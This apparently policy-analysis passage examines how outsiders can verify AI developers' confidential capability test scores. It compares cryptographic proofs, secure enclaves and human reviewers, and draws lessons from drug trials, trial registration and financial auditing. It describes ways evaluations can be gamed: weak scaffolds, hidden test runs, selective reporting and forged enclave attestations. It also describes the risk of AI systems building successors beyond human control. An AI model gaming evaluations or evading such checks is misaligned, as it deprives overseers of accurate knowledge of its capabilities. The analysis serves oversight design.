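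Research agents also need things that enclaves restrict, such as the open web access that Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs. Every outside connection could leak information, and the attestation doesn't cover anything that comes back through it. The developer could put a saved copy of the web pages and its training library inside the enclave, but then someone would have to check that software too. For tasks scored by speed, whoever hosts the computer could also slow the program down by giving it less processor time.

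### What a valid proof or attestation leaves unproved

Even if both methods worked perfectly on the 41% result, the tasks could still be unlike real research. If the grader had rejected correct solutions, a proof would certify a score that was too low. The developer could also have used a poor scaffold or a small token budget, and a locked-down test environment might give the developer a plausible excuse for testing the model weakly.

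The developer could also run the suite three times and publish a proof only for the lowest score. To prevent this, the enclave could record the start of every run in a public register, so that any missing result would be visible. In a zero-knowledge system, the developer could commit to the whole setup and let a public source of randomness determine the model's random choices. Sable already supports random choices that the company running the model doesn't control. As with any commitment scheme, private trial runs made before the commitment would stay hidden.

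With enclaves, outsiders must also trust the chip maker, because anyone who obtained its signing secrets could forge an attestation. Researchers have repeatedly published hardware weaknesses that let attackers bypass enclave protections. Manufacturers can fix some of these, and a careful verifier rejects attestations from chips with outdated firmware. It also helps if neither the developer nor the evaluator has physical access to the machine.

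Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that forging the result would require breaking every manufacturer's enclave. But this also increases the risk of a leak, since breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the tasks or the model's weights.

### Compared with a human reviewer

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave | Reviewer under confidentiality |
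|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for 120 research tasks | Perhaps \$1 million or more | About 3% to 15% more computing, plus engineering and code review | About 360 hours to read three attempts per task |
| Whom outsiders must trust | Whoever checked the proof software | The chip maker, the host and whoever checked the software | The reviewer, and the developer to hand over complete files |
| What it can confirm | The model produced these tokens | This software, model and task set produced this score | The tasks, tools and grading make sense |
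| What it can easily miss | False tool outputs | Anything that happened outside the enclave | Forged or missing records |

Both technologies still need people. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger bottleneck than computing. NCC Group (2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing the Private AI Compute cloud service for Google, and they didn't examine the underlying enclave platform. By comparison, reading all 360 attempts in the suite would take 45 person-days at eight hours a day. The comparison is rough because a cloud service is much larger than a test system and a reviewed enclave could be used for many tests.

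A regulator who can get only one of the three should choose the reviewer, because a bad grader or a weak scaffold can move the score across the threshold even if nobody forges anything. Enclaves become more attractive when the same suite will test many models. A reviewer could approve the tasks, tools and grader once, and each new model could then run in an enclave that confirms nobody has changed them.

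## How drug regulation, trial registration and financial audit check secret data

Other industries already have outsiders check confidential data, as a reviewer does when reading an AI developer's confidential tasks. Drug regulators have reanalysed companies' confidential trial data for decades, and auditors have examined companies' private accounts for even longer. Both have failed many times, and those failures show which arrangements work.

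### Drug regulation

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application. For each trial, it states in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. After the trial, it reports the results using those methods and gives the raw data to the FDA, whose statisticians reanalyse it. Doctors who prescribe the drug don't get the same access (*In the Literature*, 2009).

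*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how much this difference in access mattered. The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
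|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journal articles reported 51 trials, 94% of them as positive, but only 51% of the trials in the FDA's files were positive. The drugs' average benefit over a placebo also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. Eleven trials were published as positive although the FDA had not judged them so. In those trials, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance, and nine of the articles left that outcome out.

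*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* later counted only nine trials that were completely missing from the literature, because many others appeared in articles that combined several trials. But those articles rarely gave each trial's own result against the placebo. The drugs weren't useless. Psychiatric News notes that the FDA had seen the unpublished data and still approved every one of them. Selective publication misled doctors, but not the regulator, about how well the drugs worked.

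Someone who reads only system cards is in the same position as those doctors. The European AI Office is closer to the FDA's position, but the FDA gets the data on every patient, while the AI Office automatically receives as few as five samples from each test. If it had a record of every attempt at all 120 tasks, the AI Office could regrade them and recompute the 41% itself.

Turner and colleagues could do their study because the FDA's reviews eventually become public. They downloaded the newer reviews from the FDA's website and got the older ones from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit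 had roughly halved. The newer group included only 15 negative trials, so these figures are rough. The AI Office could do the same by publishing its own reviews, leaving out the test tasks, once newer models have replaced the ones it reviewed.

Drug companies hand over their data to the FDA because they can't sell a drug without its approval. That power would be harder to copy for AI, because a developer doesn't need anyone's approval to let its own staff use a model.

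Drug companies and AI developers also have opposite incentives to test well. A sloppy drug trial tends to blur the difference between drug and placebo, so a company that wants to show a benefit has a reason to run a good one. A sloppy test helps an AI developer that wants its model to stay below a capability threshold. Some antidepressant trials include a safeguard that AI developers could adopt. These trials give a third group of patients an established drug, and if that drug also fails to beat the placebo, the trial was probably too weak to detect a benefit. A developer could likewise run its test suite on an older model known to be capable of similar work. If the older model also did badly, the reviewer should suspect a flaw in the test.

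### Independent data monitoring boards

In many large trials, neither the company nor the doctors know which patients are getting the drug until the trial ends. An independent data monitoring board does know. This small group of clinicians and statisticians, who have no stake in the result, reviews the data at agreed points during the trial. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming patients, is clearly working, or has almost no chance of showing a benefit.

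The board follows written rules because repeated looks at the data make false results more likely. Suppose a company tests an ineffective drug for a benefit at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% level each time and stopping as soon as it finds one. Its chance of a false success is about 14%. Boards therefore usually demand much stronger evidence to stop a trial early than they would at the end.

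A developer that runs its suite on successive checkpoints can likewise stop at a convenient score. If a board of outsiders automatically received every result, it would have seen the 47% and the 52% before the developer decided which score to report. The board could also warn the company's directors as soon as a model in training crossed a capability threshold, perhaps months before the system card came out. This would work only if the developer couldn't run the suite outside the system that reports to the board.

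### Trial registration

Researchers set up public trial registers to stop people from seeing their results and then choosing which to report. Before a trial starts, its organisers enter the primary outcome, the result that will decide whether the treatment worked, and the secondary outcomes, and the register records the date. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made advance registration a condition of publication, as Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) describe in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*. A cryptographic commitment to a task suite is a form of registration that keeps the contents secret.

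The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

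Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some other measure of heart disease. If the researchers who ran the later trials had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in about half of them, close to the earlier rate.

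This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, because medicine was changing in other ways at the same time. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some rival explanations. For example, the later trials were just as likely to compare a drug with a placebo. But new heart drugs may also have become less promising, or ordinary care may have improved, leaving new drugs less to add.

Comparisons within a single period suggest that registration has a smaller effect. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found no significant difference among acupuncture trials, with significant results in 56% of unregistered trials and 53% of registered ones.

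Such mixed results may be partly because nobody checks the entries. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues compared every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks with what its researchers had declared in advance. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require researchers to disclose any change of outcome. Of 67 trials, 58 broke the guidelines. On average, researchers added about five new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

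Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter they received, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. The journals chose not to enforce the rule, even though checking a trial took only one to seven hours.

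An AI developer could use a register in much the same way. A suite of 120 tasks can produce dozens of scores, such as a score for engineering tasks alone or for a particular token budget, so the developer should declare in advance which score it will compare with the threshold. Someone with the power to penalise the developer should then check the system card against that declaration. An evaluator that depends on the developer for access is poorly placed to do this, as is a journal that depends on researchers for its articles.

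Practice runs done privately before a test is registered don't show up in any register, and they are a much bigger problem in AI than in drug trials. An AI developer can run a task suite in a few days, whereas a large drug trial takes years and needs hospitals, ethics committees and thousands of patients, so a company would struggle to run one secretly.

### What a financial auditor does

Auditors can't check every transaction in a large company, so they check a sample and look for material errors, meaning errors large enough to change a reasonable investor's decision. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of profit before tax. For a company with a pre-tax profit of \$200 million, errors would be material if they total \$10 million or more.

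Materiality applies well to test scores, because how far a score is from the threshold determines how large an error matters. With 49 of 120 tasks solved, the model would reach the 50% threshold if the grader had wrongly failed 11 solutions. A reviewer who regraded a random 16 of the 71 failures would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those errors, and could then regrade the rest. If the model had solved 58 tasks, two errors would be enough, and the reviewer would need to regrade 48 of the 62 failures for the same chance of finding one.

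Auditors also have strong leverage over a company that withholds records they need, because they can refuse to approve its accounts, which can frighten investors and cut off loans. An AI evaluator's refusal has much less effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research.

Investors can sue an auditor whose careless work cost them money, and regulators can fine it or ban it, so the auditor has more to lose than the client's fee. The same liability could ruin a small AI evaluator and discourage others from starting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice.

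The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how an audit can still fail. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. According to press reports at the time, EY had for several years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank that supposedly held the money. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on certain new clients.

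Just as a financial auditor asks a company's bank, someone checking a private AI test could ask the company that rents computers to the developer. Its records could show that the developer had used enough computing for three runs of the test suite but reported only one. This check would not work for a developer that owns its data centres, and some cloud companies may not be independent because they are also major investors in the developers they serve.

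### Inspecting the auditors

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly the riskier ones, and look at whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. An audit without enough evidence counts as deficient, even if the accounts turn out to be right. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*, give these deficiency rates:

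| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors favour risky audits, so the rate for audits in general is probably lower. Still, these auditors often failed to gather enough evidence, even though they had agreed rules, trained staff and a regulator watching them. AI evaluators have no comparable inspector, so their rate is unknown.

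The sudden improvement in 2025 may not mean that audits got better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the fall in the four largest firms' combined rate from 20% to 8%. EY credits a \$1 billion investment in technology and staff, but the blog post suggests that the board has become a more lenient inspector. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members. The board's budget had fallen by 9%, Canadian Accountant reports, and its fines halved in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

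Firms can challenge findings before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the firms improved or the board removed findings. An inspector of AI evaluators should at least publish how many findings it dropped between its draft and final reports. METR did something similar when it disclosed how many issues had disappeared from its 2025 review of Anthropic.

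The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. In September, PCAOB (2026) expanded two earlier reports because firms hadn't done so. The same rule would suit AI well with a much shorter period, since new models arrive every few months. An evaluator could agree to such terms with a developer over a faulty grader or a missing run. The developer would also have to correct any score it had already published.

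### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator.

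The old system sensibly limited auditors to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of any auditor that filed false reports. But factories chose their auditors and paid them, typically about 24,000 rupees per audit. Taking all the measurements would have cost more than that, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

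- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The researchers also had engineers repeat some readings at factories that still used the old system, to check how honestly auditors reported under it. Auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

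The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The factories also polluted less, probably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. The regulator often imposed penalties, including cutting off a factory's electricity.

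Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If factories could choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat readings a factory could bribe its auditor. Most of the factories made textiles, and the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

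The old system in Gujarat closely resembles arrangements now developing in AI, such as Anthropic's contract with Accenture and the auditors that companies will hire under the White House accord. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund, and for a public body to assign evaluators to companies and pay them from that fund. Brundage and colleagues call for work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

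Repeat checks would also work for AI tests. A second team could regrade 24 of the 120 tasks, chosen after the first team had finished. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be riskier. Two honest teams should get the same reading of a chimney's emissions, but a model's score depends on how well a team tests it. An evaluator that would lose money if its score differed from the second team's might not try an unusual method that could have raised the score.

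### Where the parallel with auditing breaks down

Brundage and colleagues use financial audit as a model for AI auditing and propose a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They suggest that this body check the quality of an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. Several contributors work for organisations that could become such auditors, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of the work.

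They also acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed enough criteria for auditing advanced AI. Accountants have detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue, so an auditor can say that a company broke them. There are no such rules for how many attempts a model should get at a research task, or for deciding whether a task resembles real research. Ajeya Cotra's point about the lack of standardised claims is therefore a serious objection to copying every part of financial auditing. An auditor can still confirm narrower claims, such as that the developer ran the test suite three times. But if it certified the broader conclusion that the model was safe, it would wrongly suggest that there are agreed methods for deciding this.

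Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The experiment in Gujarat drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while OpenAI's programme for embedded evaluators began with four organisations that do different kinds of work. If only two or three teams can judge a research task, each will soon be assigned to the same developer again. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms team up with specialists. This would increase the number of staff faster than the number of people able to judge AI research.

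Company accounts cover a fixed period, so an auditor's opinion on last year's figures doesn't go out of date, but a developer can change a model or the software around it the day after an evaluator signs off. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when those conditions change. An evaluator reviewing the 41% could state, for example, that the conclusions apply to one version of the model with up to 10 million tokens per task. They would then lapse on the day the developer's researchers switched to a stronger version.

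## How much weight an unverified number should carry in a decision

Regulators and legislators often have to act before anyone has checked a developer's figure. How much a claim like "our model is below the threshold" should change their minds depends on how likely the developer would be to make it if the model were above the threshold.

### A worked example in probabilities

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 models, 300 of which are over a capability threshold. Developers whose models are under the threshold report "under" 95% of the time and otherwise report "over", by mistake or out of caution. Developers whose models are over the threshold report "under" half the time.

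The regulator would receive 665 correct reports of "under" and 150 false ones. After an unverified "under", the chance that the model is really over is

$$\frac{150}{665+150}\approx 18\%$$

The report is somewhat useful because it lowers the chance that the model is over the threshold from 30% to 18%, but nearly one in five models with such a report is still over. If verification cut the share of over-threshold models falsely reported as under from a half to a tenth, there would be only 30 such false reports, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

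An unverified "over" is much more informative. The regulator would get 150 correct reports of "over" and 35 false ones, so a model reported as "over" has about an 81% chance of being over the threshold.

The false reports of "under" can be honest mistakes. In October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, although it thought serious under-elicitation unlikely. Its policy page still lists this finding (Anthropic, 2026). Evidence can also arrive late. Zinner compared versions of the company's draft prospectus and noticed that, on 2 November 2026, the company added that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterwards.

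The starting assumption that 30% of models are over the threshold matters as much as the report does. If 60% were over, an unverified report that a model is under it would still leave a 44% chance that the model is over. Public benchmarks and earlier models' results can help set the starting figure, which should rise as models improve.

A score can also tell the regulator more than the word "under". Dropping a few tasks or setting a tight token budget usually moves a score by several points, not by forty, so false reports should cluster just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and developers report these scores:

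| Reported score | Models really under | Models really over | Chance that the model is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 560 | 30 | 5% |
| 40% to 50% | 105 | 120 | 53% |

A reported 41% would then make the regulator more worried than before, while an unverified 20% would reassure the regulator almost as much as verified confirmation that the score was under the threshold. The exact percentages depend on the invented figures, but a score just under the threshold generally deserves more checking than one far below it.

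### When to believe an admission

People tend to believe a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests, and the 81% shows why. Developers whose models are under the threshold rarely claim that they are over it, because the claim would bring extra safeguards and no benefit.

That changes if developers also benefit from reporting a high number. Suppose developers with models under the threshold reported "over" 30% of the time to impress investors. There would be 210 false reports of "over" and still only 150 correct ones, so the chance that a model reported as "over" is actually over the threshold would drop from 81% to 42%.

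Anthropic's prospectus is an example of mixed motives. The company's shares began trading nine days after it declared its AI research threshold met, and it ended the day with a market value of \$1.75 trillion after the largest public stock offering ever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who accepted that would see faster research as good news. Lawyers also like to include every plausible risk in a prospectus, because investors can sue over an omitted one.

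The admission also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it might have. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that reaching the threshold commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It doesn't oblige the company to pause. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those on its own. Mild consequences make a report that a model is over the threshold less convincing, but they also give a developer less reason to falsely report that it is under.

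The admission may still be true, and METR's investigation supports it. But that support comes from METR's access to the company's data, and the prospectus alone would deserve much less confidence.

Claims of restraint need at least as much caution. On the first day of trading, Amodei compared AI progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. He suggested driving at 90 and using the rest for safety. Outsiders can't check whether the company is doing this without knowing how fast it is progressing and how fast it could have progressed.

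### How the wording of a threshold can decide the result

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Suppose a threshold applies once AI alone has doubled the pace. One way to work out AI's part is to give it 80% of the added 0.9:

$$1+0.8\times 0.9=1.72$$

Another is to assume that the causes multiply each other, and to give AI 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale:

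$$1.9^{0.8}\approx 1.67$$

Both come to about 1.7, which is below 2. The earlier method, dividing by the pace without AI, gave 1.6. If the threshold instead applies once the overall pace has doubled, the figure to use is 1.9, which is too close to 2 to tell whether the threshold has been reached.

Anthropic's policy bases its threshold on the overall pace of AI progress. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of capabilities.

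Under the policy's later definition, which Zinner sets out, Anthropic meets the threshold if three conditions hold. It must "observe or expect" two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic can also meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but it doesn't consider Mythos 5.2 close to that.

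The choice of baseline can matter as much as the share of the speedup due to AI. The industry's pace nearly doubled in 2024, so a company that only kept up would come close to a doubling if the policy used a baseline from before then. Anthropic's definition guards against this by also comparing the current pace with the company's fastest extended progress without significant help from AI.

It also compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without such help. If that means Anthropic's pace today with the same staff and computers, the ratio is about 1.6. But that ratio would already be due entirely to AI, so a separate condition about AI's share would be unnecessary. The 1.9 therefore seems the better figure.

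| What has to double | Figure to compare with 2 | Has it doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of progress, through AI alone | 1.6 to 1.7 | Probably not |
| The overall pace, with AI as a substantial cause | 1.9 | Too close to call |
| The overall pace the company expects | Unpublished forecasts | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Staff productivity | About 12, by staff's own estimates | Yes, if those estimates are even roughly right |

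Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought METR's findings already appeared to put Anthropic over the threshold. Anthropic based its own declaration partly on forecasts, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Neither statement settles when the company crossed the line. METR thought it plausible that this had happened by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Outsiders can follow some of Cotra's reasoning because the policy and part of METR's report are public, but they can't follow Anthropic's. The prospectus doesn't name the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and the company's redactions stopped METR from describing its forecasts.

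The answer can still change with how progress is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If he is right to allow for that, Anthropic's test scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast, which is well short of a doubling under either of the first two wordings. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Rodriguez, who describes the exchange, adds that METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly always found that the pace had about doubled.

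A regulator who writes a threshold of this kind should therefore specify what has to double, the baseline period, whether unreleased models count, and whether a forecast is enough. Otherwise the developer will make those choices, possibly after seeing the results.

### How far to trust developers

California mainly accepts developers' figures and penalises false ones. This costs little, and nobody outside the company needs to see its secrets. In the worked example, if penalties cut the rate of false "under" reports from 50% to 30%, the chance that a model reported as "under" is really over would fall from 18% to 12%.

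But penalties do little about honest mistakes, and they deter dishonest reports only if the expected fine is larger than the gain. Suppose a developer saves \$50 million in safeguards by falsely reporting "under". A \$1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. A \$600 million fine would, but only if someone checks often enough that the chance of being caught is more than one in twelve.

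In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check developers' results at one of four AI Assurance Levels. These range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. If an audited score were reported with its level, readers could tell whether the auditor had only read a few documents or could have caught a hidden test run.

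The levels would be most useful if each came with an estimate of how often a false "under" gets through. The rate of one in ten in the worked example was an assumption, and nobody has measured the real rate for any kind of AI audit. One way to measure it would be to plant errors in practice files and count how many the auditors catch. Until then, a higher level justifies more confidence, but not any particular percentage.

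Even METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic fell well short of the highest level, because the investigation was temporary and relied on data that Anthropic's staff had collected. An audit report should make clear which conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see. METR tried to do this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

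Who chooses the auditor also matters. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside review of risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. This is better than leaving the choice to the managers whose work is under review. But thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

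An unverified claim of safety is probably still some evidence. In the worked example, it would be no evidence only if developers over the threshold reported "under" as often as everyone else, which would leave the chance at 30%. That assumption seems too pessimistic, since Anthropic did eventually report that it had crossed its own threshold.

The strict view does make sense, though, as a rule for granting permission. A drug regulator may privately believe a company's trial results and still refuse to approve the drug until it has seen the data. The same rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to pay for verification. It would be hard on small developers that couldn't afford an audit, so a regulator should apply it only where a mistake would do serious harm.

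The remaining proposal is to compel disclosure to legislators. The subpoena that thezvi supports would cover METR's full report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know about the acceleration. The developer would no longer decide who sees the evidence, and elected representatives could learn of a risk before the public did. But legislators would get only the records the company had kept, and most of them couldn't tell whether a grader had wrongly rejected a correct solution. They would need technical staff or outside experts to read the files, and each extra reader would make a leak more likely.

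These approaches work better together. Audits make it more likely that violations will be caught and penalized, and a developer that refuses an audit can still be subpoenaed. The strict rule is best kept for irreversible decisions.

### Matching the proof to the decision

A simple rule helps to decide how much proof is enough. If a precaution costs $C$, and going without it would cost $L$ if the model is over the threshold, the precaution is worth taking when the chance $p$ that the model is over satisfies

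$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

This assumes that the precaution would prevent the whole loss. The amounts in the following decisions are invented too.

#### Calling a hearing

A legislator's adviser has to decide whether to mention the 41% in a briefing and recommend a hearing. If the figure is wrong, the briefing will need a correction and the hearing may waste an afternoon. An unverified number is good enough for this decision, provided the briefing names the developer as its source and lists what the developer left out. The adviser should still compare the claim with public benchmarks.

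#### Requiring extra safeguards

A regulator has to decide whether a developer must spend \$100 million on better security and monitoring. Without these safeguards, a model over the threshold would cause \$1 billion in expected damage, so they are worth requiring if the probability $p$ that the model is over the threshold is above 10%. After an unverified report that the model is under the threshold, $p$ is 18%, so the regulator should require the safeguards. If the report is verified, $p$ is 4% and the regulator can waive them.

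The regulator can calculate in advance what verification is worth. Without it, the regulator always requires the safeguards, which cost \$100 million per model. If the results are verified, the regulator can waive the safeguards for 695 of the 1,000 models and accept the damage from the 30 of those that are really over. This lowers the average cost to about \$60 million per model, so verification is worth up to \$40 million per model. Having reviewers read every attempt in a suite of 120 tasks would cost far less than that.

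If a precaution is easy to take, it can be better to take it without waiting to find out whether it is needed. Anthropic did this with its reports on whether its models might sabotage people's work. By February 2026 it found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold then in force, and the assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

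#### Removing human supervision

Suppose a law requires people to approve every major training run, and a company asks for an exemption because its models are still below the threshold. If the company is wrong, AI systems could start building their successors with nobody in a position to stop them. If that would be 1,000 times as harmful as keeping the rule, the government should refuse the exemption unless $p$, the probability that the company is wrong, is below 0.1%.

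One verified report of "under" leaves $p$ at 4%, which is far too high. A second check of the same quality would bring it down to about 0.5% and a third to about 0.05%, but only if the checks were independent. Three reviewers who read the same incomplete files would all miss a test run left out of those files. Some of the evidence would therefore have to come from sources the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's computing records or an outside team's own tests of the strongest internal model.

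Even three independent checks wouldn't justify the exemption if the threshold were set at the wrong level. In objecting to Anthropic's February report, METR pointed out that a model can fall short of full automation and still be dangerous. Nobody can currently put the chance of a misplaced threshold below one in a thousand, so the government should keep the approval rule, however good the developer's number looks.
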